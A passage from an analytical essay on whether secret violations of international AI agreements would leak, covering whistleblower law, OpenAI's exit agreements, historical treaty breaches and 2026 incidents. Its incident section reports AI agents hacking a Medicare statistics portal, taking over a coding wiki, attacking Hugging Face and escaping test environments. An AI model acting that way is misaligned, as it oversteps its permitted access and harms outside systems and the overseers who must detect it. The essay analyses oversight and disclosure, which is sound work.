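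The choice of cases biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Secrets that are still kept cannot appear in any sample, so nobody knows what share of all secrets comes out, a point that *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* takes from the philosopher David Coady. All three of Grimes's cases also come from the United States, an open country. Its rivals can make some use of the resulting rate, but a rival of China has no comparable one.

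The secret did not always end when the first person objected. Frederic Whitehurst, a scientist at the FBI, wrote hundreds of letters to superiors, who ignored them for years. People raised ethical doubts about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it continued until 1972. Portnoy's fourth condition applies here too, since a report has little effect until it reaches someone who will act on it.

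In the original paper, the calculated chance that a secret had come out could fall as the conspirators died, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this and left the formula for a group of constant size unchanged. That formula never gives more than a 63 per cent chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know the secret, but the distortion is small for groups of a few hundred.

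### A few hundred insiders

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts the contributors that three developers named for their models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If a violation needed as many people as one of these models, Grimes's formula would give the following chances of exposure within a year.

| Model | Named contributors | At the PRISM rate | At the FBI rate |
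|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 287 | 0.1% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3 | 529 | 0.2% | 11.4% |
| Gemini | 1,254 | 0.5% | 23.2% |

Even at the highest figure, the secret has a better than three-in-four chance of surviving the year. At the PRISM rate, a secret shared by Gemini's contributors would take about 135 years to reach an even chance of exposure. The number of people who know a secret helps a rival only when it is very large. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied roughly the PRISM rate to a hypothetical plot among 52,765 employees of public health bodies and found an even chance of exposure after 171 weeks. Melman's missile builders would also have numbered in the tens of thousands if they had worked for only a year or two, but a rival would have far fewer potential informants in AI.

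The headcounts are rough. They leave out the people who build and maintain data centres, suppliers' employees, and many others at the AI companies. OpenAI's list also omits the Microsoft staff who supported the training. But a government that planned a violation would pick a smaller, more loyal team and tell most of its members as little as possible. OpenAI named only 85 people as core contributors to GPT-4, and a secret kept by 85 people would have a 2 per cent chance of coming out in a year at the FBI rate.

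Insiders' willingness to talk matters at least as much as their number. A violation would have an even chance of exposure within a year if about one in 240 of GPT-4's contributors gave the secret away annually. This is close to the rate in the FBI scandal, counting only the 28 analysts, so it isn't absurd for an open country, where some AI employees have already spoken out against their employers. In a closed country, fear could easily lower the rate. If it fell to a tenth of the FBI rate, the chance of exposure for a team the size of Gemini's would drop from 23 to 3 per cent. Defectors did help to expose the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, but only after many years.

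The illustrative open state described earlier had a 60 per cent chance of exposing its government's violation within a year. By the formula, about 10,000 insiders would have to know of the violation for leaks alone to produce that chance at the FBI rate. A rival that thinks a democracy is this likely to expose a violation is therefore assuming that exposure would come mostly from sources other than leaks, or that AI engineers are much readier to talk than the staff in Grimes's three cases.

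### When AI does the work

AI is also reducing the number of people a violation requires. It already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. If a project that once took 1,254 people needed only 100, its chance of being exposed within a year would fall, at the FBI rate, from 23 per cent to a little over 2 per cent. The real drop could be steeper, because a government can vet and watch 100 people more closely than 1,254.

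*Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that some people would still be involved even if AI took over all the engineering, including senior managers, overseers, and the staff who build and repair data centres. Builders and electricians could reveal a hidden data centre, but they would be less likely than AI engineers to know that a declared one was running a forbidden job.

One proposed remedy is to make the AI systems themselves report violations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest designing AI systems to refuse work that breaks an international agreement. They thought this would probably be feasible for 2024's systems after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A government that wanted to cheat would also try to remove the safeguard. The people who removed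 it could talk, but there might be very few of them.

Automation therefore weakens openness more than command. A ministry that wants to control its own companies can still demand computer records and electricity readings after the engineers have gone, but a foreign rival that relied on engineers to report violations out of conscience has lost its source. A rival of an open state loses more, because a closed state's engineers were already less likely to talk.

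### What a whistleblower programme would need

A treaty could try to make each remaining insider more likely to report a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that even encrypted messages may not be safe, because a government can film its engineers and tamper with their computers. Its programme would instead have employees go in person to a building that the foreign inspectors control. Everyone in a relevant job would visit regularly and stay for the same length of time, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informant.

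Inside, employees could read what their company had declared about their own work and say whether it was true. This deals with part of Portnoy's third condition, since an engineer who doesn't know about a violation may still see that a declared run is too small. The inspected country could supervise the computer that holds the declarations, but would not see the employee's screen. The two governments would agree in advance on what inspectors could ask, and employees could not hand over models, data or code. Informants might receive money, but only after independent evidence confirmed their story.

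Scher and Thiergart judge whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious, because their success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. The leak arithmetic supports the more cautious view. But neither method needs new technology, so governments could start using both while better instruments are still in development.

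The scheme depends heavily on the inspected government, which must accept a foreign office on its territory, make companies send their staff, and supply an honest list of who works on what. Inspectors could check the list against publications and social media, and test whether visitors know what their supposed jobs require. Any impostor could also reveal the deception. The largest suppliers, some with around 100,000 employees, could send only their most relevant staff.

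Beijing could probably order its companies to take part more easily than Washington could, since American firms might go to court to protect their trade secrets. In this respect, command would help create the openness that a closed state lacks. But the Chinese authorities would also decide what happened to the visitors afterwards. Equal visits may hide an informant's identity for a while, but an inspection soon afterwards could narrow the suspects to a handful of people. The programme offers asylum, but this is of little use to an engineer whose family cannot leave the country.

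## What comes to light inside AI companies in democracies

No treaty on AI provides for international inspectors, so an American engineer who discovered a breach of an AI pledge today would have no inspector to report it to. The engineer could tell a manager, the authorities or a reporter, and the law treats these choices very differently. Most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so that state's law is the natural place to start.

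### Who may report, and to whom

California adopted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, bars these companies from punishing certain employees for reporting or using contracts to stop them from reporting. These employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They can sue if the company retaliates. If they show that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

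The protection covers fewer people and fewer dangers than this suggests. Employees who report a danger that is still legal are protected only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if the danger is catastrophic. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines that as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Other employees can rely on an older state law, but it protects only reports of illegal conduct. Contractors have neither protection, although companies often hire them to test models. LawAI, a legal research institute, also doubts in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that a $10,000 fine would deter a company with revenue of more than $500 million.

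A training run can exceed an agreed ceiling without endangering 50 people. If Congress or California had made the ceiling law, the older state law would protect any employee who reported the run to a government agency. If the ceiling existed only in a communiqué, breaking it would not be illegal, and the employee would have no clear protection. A low ceiling could also leave employees outside SB 53. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations and relying partly on whistleblowers to enforce the ban. A company could exceed that limit fiftyfold and still be too small for SB 53 to apply.

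The European Union protects more people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who report breaches of EU law, and extends to their relatives. From 2 August 2026, it also covers breaches of the EU's AI Act. Whistleblowers may go to national or EU authorities, and may go public if the authorities do not act in time or the danger is imminent. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency. But the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where a state-directed violation would be most likely. European protection is also of limited use to an engineer in San Francisco employed under California law.

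In August 2026, the United States still had no federal whistleblower law written for AI, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect AI staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered almost the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

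Other drafts in Congress could weaken California's existing whistleblower protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. If such a clause overrode SB 53's whistleblower section before Congress passed a substitute, American AI staff would have less protection than they do now.

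None of these laws or bills names a foreign government or a treaty body among the protected recipients. Even Senator Chuck Grassley's proposal is meant, according to his office, for disclosures "to the federal government, including Congress". An engineer who took evidence of a forbidden run to Chinese inspectors would be unprotected, and might be prosecuted for passing on trade secrets or classified material. Yet the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to check what developers do, alongside audits, software and hardware. A treaty that relied on insiders would first need each country to add the treaty's inspectors to its list of protected recipients.

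Current American laws do more for command than for openness. They help officials learn what companies are doing, but mostly let those officials decide whether to tell anyone else. Under SB 53, companies send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public may never see them. Such reporting helps a government that wants to keep its word detect violations by companies, but it is nearly useless when the state directs the violation, because an engineer who reported it would be telling a government that already knew. SB 53 even excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

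### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can silence its staff without help from the state. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade those who signed to reveal that it existed, so they could not explain their silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign even though he risked losing nearly $2 million.

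The news site Vox published the terms in May 2024. Within days OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it began to release former staff from the promise. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company gave way because of media coverage, as the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

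The episode partly supports the argument from openness. The press exposed an arrangement that a powerful company had wanted to keep private, and it didn't need any official's permission. But the arrangement had kept the people who signed it quiet, and ending it took someone prepared to lose a fortune. Grimes's leak calculation assumes a fixed yearly chance that each insider talks. In practice, that chance depends on what insiders stand to lose by talking, and an employer can use a contract to make them lose more.

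SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop protected employees from reporting to the authorities, but not contracts that stop them from talking to the press, even though the press revealed the exit agreements. The law also doesn't remove the fear of dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for unrelated misconduct, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that the remaining staff will draw their own conclusions.

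### From incident to disclosure in 2026

The incidents of 2026 give a better idea of how fast news gets out. The best documented took place in Australia, where OpenAI had set an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

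Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

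OpenAI therefore took 83 days to tell the agency. It knew about the breach for at least the last 29 of those days, though it may not have known before then. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the company apologised and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he considered its direct effects minor. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

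The public knows these dates because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents and a minister tabled them on 23 November. Five months after the breach, the legislature established who had known what, though it had not discovered the breach. Although the government was the victim, it wanted to control when the news came out, and the papers show its staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before Canberra was ready.

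Other cases from that year surfaced in several ways.

| Case | When it happened | Who brought out the details | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter the systems of three organisations | From April | Anthropic | Up to about four months |
| OpenAI agents take over a German coding wiki | From mid-May | Outside researchers and Reuters | Almost four months |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI | 83 days to tell the agency |
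| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July | OpenAI and two independent firms | Four to eight weeks for a technical report |
| Earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments | Not public when reported | Unnamed sources, through the press | Unknown |
| Two incidents that OpenAI rated "critical" | Months before October | OpenAI | Months |

Regulators discovered none of these cases. Only the fifth may have started with insiders, since CTech attributed it to unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's expanded investigation. The agents made more than 15,000 edits on the wiki. OpenAI had known for weeks and kept quiet, and later explained that the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported data showing that the agents had reached more websites than OpenAI had described. One clue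 was a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, where the agents had requested a single news item tens of thousands of times.

OpenAI announced a framework for publishing such incidents only after the wiki story. It published the first six reports in mid-September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company did not discover or disclose the two critical ones until months after they occurred. OpenAI published nearly all of this itself, but the order of events suggests that outsiders who had already found part of the story pushed it to do so.

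The law did little to speed disclosure. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover the events then known. California's SB 53 requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the incident must normally involve death, injury, property damage or a model that deceives its own developer. Had the rule applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia, but the report would have gone to California. Australia now plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it rapidly, in effect seeking more command over them.

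### What an incident can reveal about a pledge

None of these incidents broke an AI pledge, because no government had promised to prevent them. Nobody had ordered the agents to do what they did, either. The agents also left traces on other people's computers, where the victims and outside researchers could find them. A forbidden training run would leave no such traces, because it would stay inside the company's own data centres.

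These disclosures show how little a company may know about its own systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said their staff did not notice at first when models broke out. A government that depends on its companies for information is unlikely to learn of such a failure before they do. A pledge to limit what AI agents may do could therefore be violated without the company or its government noticing.

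If a violation were deliberate, discovery would take no time, unlike in the Medicare case, because the managers who ordered an oversized training run would know about it from the first day. Disclosure would take longer, because they would have far stronger reasons to stay silent than OpenAI had in August. Admitting to a rogue agent brings embarrassment and perhaps a fine, but a company that admitted to a treaty breach could lose its model and draw its government into a diplomatic crisis. Such a secret would probably last much longer than 29 days.

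Once a pause has lasted two years, the halted leader in Gan's scenario has 5.7 months to react. Even a delay of three or four months would use up more than half of that time.

### Promises that outsiders have scored

In 2023, leading AI companies also made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House, which included testing their models before release and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on these commitments, using what the companies had made public about their conduct.

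The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had done what it promised. The company may still have kept its promise, and there are good reasons not to publish security details. But a foreign government reading the same documents would have the same difficulty telling whether it had. Two years after companies in an open country made public promises, skilled outsiders could confirm only about half of what they were looking for. A country can have a free press and independent courts without requiring companies to publish the evidence that would show whether they kept their promises.

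The study also measures which documents companies publish, rather than whether they report incidents. OpenAI had the best disclosure score in 2025, but a year later it withheld the wiki incident because it thought the public had already heard enough about similar ones. A good score is therefore a weak guide to how a company will handle bad news.

### The cases nobody has found

The table includes only incidents that have come to light. Any incident from May 2026 that was known by mid-October took at most five and a half months to surface. If another from the same month stays hidden until 2028, its delay will be far longer than any in the table, but it can't be included in an average yet. The typical delay is therefore longer than the known cases suggest, and we can't calculate from them how much longer.

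Comparing OpenAI's 19 incidents with those found by outsiders would not give a reliable estimate of the total. Statisticians sometimes estimate a hidden total from the overlap between two lists. If, hypothetically, outsiders had found six incidents and three were among OpenAI's 19, the company would have caught about half of what the outsiders caught, which suggests a total of about 38. But this method requires independent lists, and OpenAI knew what reporters were finding when it decided what to publish. Both lists also favour incidents that touched somebody else's website. An agent that misbehaved entirely within the company's own network would be missing from the outsiders' list, and perhaps from OpenAI's as well.

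A rival that only counted published cases could easily draw the wrong conclusion, because a company that never looked for breaches would have a cleaner record than one that did. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back through billions of runs to look for such incidents.

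## When press and courts expose a government and when they protect it

A company can use contracts, lawyers and the threat of dismissal to hide a breach, and a government can also use secrecy laws, prosecutors and sometimes judges who share its aims. Openness therefore has the most difficulty exposing a breach when a democracy's own government is the violator. Germany in the 1920s, Britain in the late 1980s and the United States in the late 1990s each hid activities that were hard to reconcile with a promise the government had made. All three secrets came out, but slowly, and other governments gained little from learning them.

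### A secret air force in a democracy

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned the country from having an air force. The armed forces, the Reichswehr, soon began to evade these limits, sometimes with and sometimes without the cabinet's knowledge. Germany was by then a democracy, the Weimar Republic, with an elected parliament and a small pacifist press that watched the generals closely.

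On 12 March 1929, the left-wing weekly *Die Weltbühne* printed a pseudonymous article on aviation by Walter Kreiser. Kreiser reported that the "coastal flight" department of the airline Lufthansa was a disguised branch of the navy. A military test unit at a Berlin airfield had moved to the other side of the field and taken a new name, to give the defence minister an easier answer if a member of parliament asked about it again. Kreiser wrote that each unit had 30 to 40 aircraft and that not all of them were always in Germany, hinting at the Soviet Union, where German pilots had trained in secret since 1925.

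Prosecutors charged Kreiser and the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, with betraying military secrets. The Reichsgericht, Germany's supreme court, tried them behind closed doors and sentenced each to 18 months in prison in November 1931. Its judges held that a citizen who wanted the law enforced could turn only to the German authorities, although in this case the authorities were breaking it. Three years earlier, the same court had criticized two other journalists for not going to the authorities first. Their lawyers had replied that the defence ministry never answered such reports.

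Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky went to prison in May 1932 and came out in December under an amnesty. The Nazis arrested him again the next year. He later won the Nobel Peace Prize, and he died in 1938 from the effects of his detention.

In *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*, Tscheu (2026) uses court and ministry files to draw a less uniform picture of the judiciary than historians who, as is often done, treat the case as typical of courts that hated the republic. Prosecutors had to investigate every complaint of treason, so they opened hundreds of cases, but the Reichsgericht convicted journalists of this offence in only eleven, most of them involving journalists with communist ties. The law allowed up to 15 years of harsh imprisonment, but the average sentence was 18 months in a fortress, the mildest form of detention. In 1928, Berthold Jacob and Friedrich Küster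 received nine months each for articles saying that many of the 80 soldiers drowned in a ferry accident were illegal short-term volunteers. An amnesty spared them the sentence, and Jacob had said in advance that he and his friends were "unconcerned" about prosecution.

The German foreign ministry did more than the judges to keep these cases few. It disliked the pacifist reporters but disliked trials even more. As the chief prosecutor, Ludwig Ebermayer, had explained in 1922, prosecuting a newspaper for revealing a hidden arms depot would be an admission that the government had wanted the depot to stay hidden. Without a prosecution, the government could tell the Allies that it was doing its best to find such places. In 1925, the ministries suspended all pending cases so that no trial would disturb the negotiations for the Locarno treaties with Germany's former enemies. The foreign ministry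 also stalled the *Weltbühne* case, which is the main reason 32 months passed between the article and the verdict.

The trial had the effect Ebermayer had feared. It gave foreign analysts, who until then had only an article in a small magazine from a group of writers whom German officials considered careless and prone to exaggeration, a finding by the country's highest judges that both units were military. The judges based that finding on sworn expert testimony. The New York Evening Post wrote that the court had "effectively confirmed the accusation". A conviction did not always confirm that a report was true. The same court had convicted Jacob and Küster for claims it considered false, because it held that even false reports could give the Allies material for complaints.

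### What the Allies did with the news

Ossietzky's daughter later asked for a retrial, arguing that the French army had already known what the magazine printed. Germany's highest criminal court refused (BGH, 1992). Under German law, an error of legal reasoning alone, however bad, cannot reopen a case. She therefore needed new facts showing that foreign governments had already known the exact details behind the conviction. Neither of the two historians she named could prove this. The only French intelligence report from the time that they could point to was dated 18 March 1929, six days after the article, and the French archives would not release the file. One of the historians concluded that the Allies had known of serious violations but not of the systematic plans for an air force, and that the article had added details to what they knew.

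Kreiser therefore probably told foreign governments something new, but they did not act on it. According to Tscheu, they already knew about most of the illegal rearmament and tolerated some of it. Earlier, in December 1926, the Manchester Guardian had reported on secret military cooperation between Germany and the Soviet Union, and former chancellor Philipp Scheidemann had repeated the charges in parliament. The German cabinet fell, but the Allied governments still withdrew their inspectors the following month, as planned.

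German diplomats worried more about foreign voters. In 1926, the envoy in Brussels reported that experienced politicians there discounted the German press campaigns against the Reichswehr, while the general public did not. Kreiser's reports on the secret trial appeared in Paris in early 1932, as a world disarmament conference was opening in Geneva, and gave French nationalists an argument against disarming. When a pacifist paper reprinted the reports, some republican members of the German parliament accused it of warmongering.

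The statistician Emil Gumbel, who had counted the treason cases at the time, later wrote a chapter on Weimar for Melman's book on inspection. He concluded that nobody can produce illegal arms on a large scale without the complicity of a government or part of one. The methods used in Germany make this plausible. Arms makers did illegal work inside ordinary factories, hid weapons in hollow walls, and kept some in what they called a floating inventory, packed in freight wagons that kept moving between stations.

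The distinction between a government and part of one matters in the German case. In the early years, some officers hid their work from ministers as well as from the Allies. In 1927, a Berlin newspaper discovered that a naval captain had put secret rearmament money into a film company. The defence minister eventually resigned, but the cabinets of those years took over the programme and continued it, first under a conservative-led coalition and then under a Social Democratic chancellor. Exposure had helped civilian ministers gain control of the violation.

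They could do so because few people with power objected. No other European country had disarmed, and most Germans thought the treaty unjust. Paul Levi, a Social Democrat who defended one of the journalists in 1928, told the court that nobody in the party's parliamentary group seriously opposed the illegal rearmament. A rival that relies on another country's parliament, courts and newspapers should therefore ask whether the people in them would want the pledge kept, because they may be independent of the government and still agree with it about the enemy.

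### Ministers, machine tools and a judge who read the papers

The British case resembles an AI pledge more closely, because it concerned a government's promise to restrict its own companies. In 1985, during the Iran-Iraq War, Britain announced that it would not approve exports of defence equipment that would significantly help either side prolong the fighting. After the ceasefire of August 1988, three junior ministers agreed to apply the rule more loosely to Iraq. They didn't tell Parliament, and the government continued to say its policy had not changed.

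One of the exporters was Matrix Churchill, an Iraqi-owned company in Coventry that made computer-controlled lathes. Iraq used them to make shells and other munitions. Officials had good reason to know this, since the company's managing director, Paul Henderson, was passing information about Iraq to British intelligence. Ministers sheltered the company's activity, so in the terms used for AI pledges, this was a state-directed violation of the announced limit.

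In December 1990, four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, The Sunday Times reported that Alan Clark, then a trade minister, had encouraged machine-tool makers to describe their exports as civilian. Clark denied it. The story might have ended there, but the customs service, which investigates and prosecutes export offences, charged Henderson and two colleagues with deceiving the government about what the lathes were for.

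The defendants argued that the government had known all along and that its own files proved it. Four ministers signed public interest immunity certificates, which state that disclosing certain documents in court would harm the public interest. Some certificates covered whole classes of documents, such as advice to ministers, regardless of their contents. But such a certificate does not bind a British judge, who can read the documents and weigh the harm of disclosure against the defendants' need for them. Judge Brian Smedley did so and ordered the government to hand over many of them. Clark then admitted on the witness stand in November 1992 that he had been "economical with the actualité", and the prosecution collapsed within days.

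A year earlier, businessmen in the related Ordtec case had faced similar charges. They pleaded guilty in 1992 after failing to obtain the government papers they needed, and the Court of Appeal did not quash their convictions until 1995. The outcomes differed largely because of what each court let the defence see.

Prime Minister John Major asked a senior judge, Sir Richard Scott, to investigate. Scott took evidence from ministers, including Major and Margaret Thatcher, and reported in February 1996 that the government had deliberately failed to tell Parliament about the changed policy. No minister resigned, and the government won the vote on the report by one. Later that year, it promised to stop claiming secrecy for whole classes of documents.

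The courts exposed a secret that the press had only partly uncovered and Parliament had missed, but only because one part of the state was prosecuting people for something another part had allowed. If customs officers had consulted the trade ministry and dropped the matter, there would have been no defendants to demand the files. A government with better command over its own departments would probably have kept the secret. The disclosure also came too late to be of use abroad, four years after ministers relaxed the rule and after Iraq had fought and lost a war against a coalition that included Britain.

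### Germ research on the edge of a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to make or keep germs in types and quantities not justified by protective or other peaceful purposes, as well as weapons designed to spread them. It permits defensive research, which can look much like the work it bans.

On 4 September 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in The New York Times on three secret American projects. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how well it would scatter its contents. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. The Pentagon also planned to make a type of anthrax that Russian scientists had already described and that might defeat the American vaccine.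 The oldest project dated from 1997 and had stayed secret for about four years, while the anthrax plan was only months old.

Whether any of this broke the treaty remains in dispute. Government lawyers argued that the work was defensive and therefore legal. Some officials had doubted that the treaty's ban on delivery devices allowed a bomb built for study. Outside critics pointed out that the United States had omitted the projects from the yearly biodefence declarations that the treaty's members had agreed to exchange. A foreign government that had secretly built a model germ bomb would have had trouble persuading Washington that its purpose was defensive.

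The reporters had relied heavily on unnamed officials, none of whom is known to have suffered for talking. The Pentagon confirmed the anthrax plan the same day. In this case, the mechanism worked about as well as its supporters could wish, since insiders talked, a newspaper published the story, and the government had to explain itself.

Foreign governments still had few ways to use what they learned. The convention has no inspectors, and a formal complaint would have gone to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Six weeks before the article, the United States had rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections, and officials told the reporters that keeping such projects secret was an important reason. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the article, followed by letters containing anthrax, and the public lost interest in whether American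 biodefence went too far.

| Case | Who disclosed it | Secret for about | Cost to them | Use to foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German air units | A journalist and an editor | Five years | 18 months in prison each, of which one man served seven | New details, but the Allies did not act |
| British exports to Iraq | Defendants, with a judge's help | Four years | Two years under prosecution | Very little, since the war was over |
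| American germ research | Three reporters and unnamed officials | Months to four years | None known | Grounds for protest, but no inspectors to send |

If secrets like these last four years on average and come out at a steady rate, the chance that a given secret surfaces in any one year is 1 − exp(−1/4), or about 22 per cent. Three cases are too few to settle the true figure, and they include only secrets that came out, so the estimate is if anything too high. Still, they suggest that the 60 per cent assumed earlier for the open state was generous. An open state may still do much better than a closed one, whose secrets can last for decades, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did. But the rival's chance of a warning within the 5.7 months that Gan's scenario allows after a two-year pause would be only about 11 per cent.

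### Why exposure takes years

Most of the delay comes from classification, the system by which a government marks information as secret and lets only approved people see it. In the United States, these people must pass a background check, sign a lifelong promise not to reveal secrets, and see only what their task requires. In the leak arithmetic, these rules lower both the number of people who know a secret and the yearly chance that each of them leaks it.

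Classification weakens legislatures and courts too. The White House can restrict briefings on the most sensitive covert operations to eight leaders of Congress, who may not tell their colleagues what they hear. American judges also defer to the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1953 in a suit against the government by the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash. The air force refused to hand over its accident report, and the justices upheld the refusal without reading it, whereas Judge Smedley chose to read the Matrix Churchill papers. The accident report became public about half a century later, and it described poor maintenance and contained little that looked like a military secret.

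Editors sometimes keep government secrets voluntarily. In 2004, James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of The New York Times learned that the National Security Agency was intercepting Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. Officials told the paper's editors that publication would help terrorists, and the editors held the story for about a year. They published it in December 2005, more than four years after the programme began, when Risen was about to reveal it in a book. In Britain, a standing committee of officials and editors advises the media on what not to print, and editors usually follow its advice, though compliance is voluntary.

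A newspaper that discovered a forbidden AI training run would face an unusually strong request of this kind. Officials normally argue that an enemy might read the story. When the story reveals an arms control violation, the rival is the reader who most needs it, so informing the rival is both the reason to publish and the harm that officials would warn against. In 1931, German judges treated the possibility that foreign armies might learn something from Kreiser's article as proof of the crime.

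Prosecutors can make sources afraid to talk. The US Espionage Act of 1917 does not let defendants argue that a disclosure served the public. Reality Winner, a contractor who sent a news site a single classified report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, received five years and three months in prison, far more than Ossietzky. Edward Snowden has lived in Russia since revealing the agency's surveillance in 2013. American courts have rarely punished those who publish. The nearest case is Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, who pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose secret documents. UNRIC's *Press Freedom Index*, a summary by the United Nations information centre for Western Europe, reports that national security laws have steadily eroded the right to information since 2001, even in democracies.

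### If a democracy made frontier AI a state secret

These rules mostly don't apply to American frontier AI because private companies build it, and their staff can usually speak to reporters without risking prosecution for espionage. Some people want to change that. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people at most tasks. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the government would take over the leading work within a few years and put it under military-grade security.

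The original Manhattan Project shows that openness would give way to secrecy. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. In 1943, government censors asked American editors to print nothing about atomic energy, and nearly all complied. When Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, began asking about the project's huge factories that year, the secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. The public learned of the bomb when the United States dropped it on Hiroshima in August 1945, but the Soviet Union had learned of it much earlier from spies.

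A secret AI project would give a government far more command but make it less open. Its own officials would approve each training run, and no company could hide one by sending misleading reports to a ministry. Contractors might still break rules, but they would do so inside guarded buildings, watched by government staff. But engineers who can now resign and publish an open letter would be committing a crime if they described their work. Outside researchers would have no public product to examine, and a judge who received a claim of state secrets might never see the evidence. After World War II, Congress made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produces it. A similar law for AI would apply to researchers who had never worked for the government.

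Such a democracy would move most of the way from the open column of the earlier table to the commanding one. A rival that mainly feared an accident at a careless company might welcome the change, but one that feared a secret government programme would lose its best reason for trusting a democracy. The government might also be more willing to cheat, because it would no longer expect to be exposed.

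The change could also come gradually and for good reasons. A laboratory that wants to stop foreign spies from stealing its models will vet its staff, monitor them for unusual behaviour and restrict what each of them can see. Each of these measures also makes it harder for an honest insider to discover and prove a violation. The rival whose spying prompted the extra security would then be less likely to learn of a violation from the press.

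### American openness in 2025 and 2026

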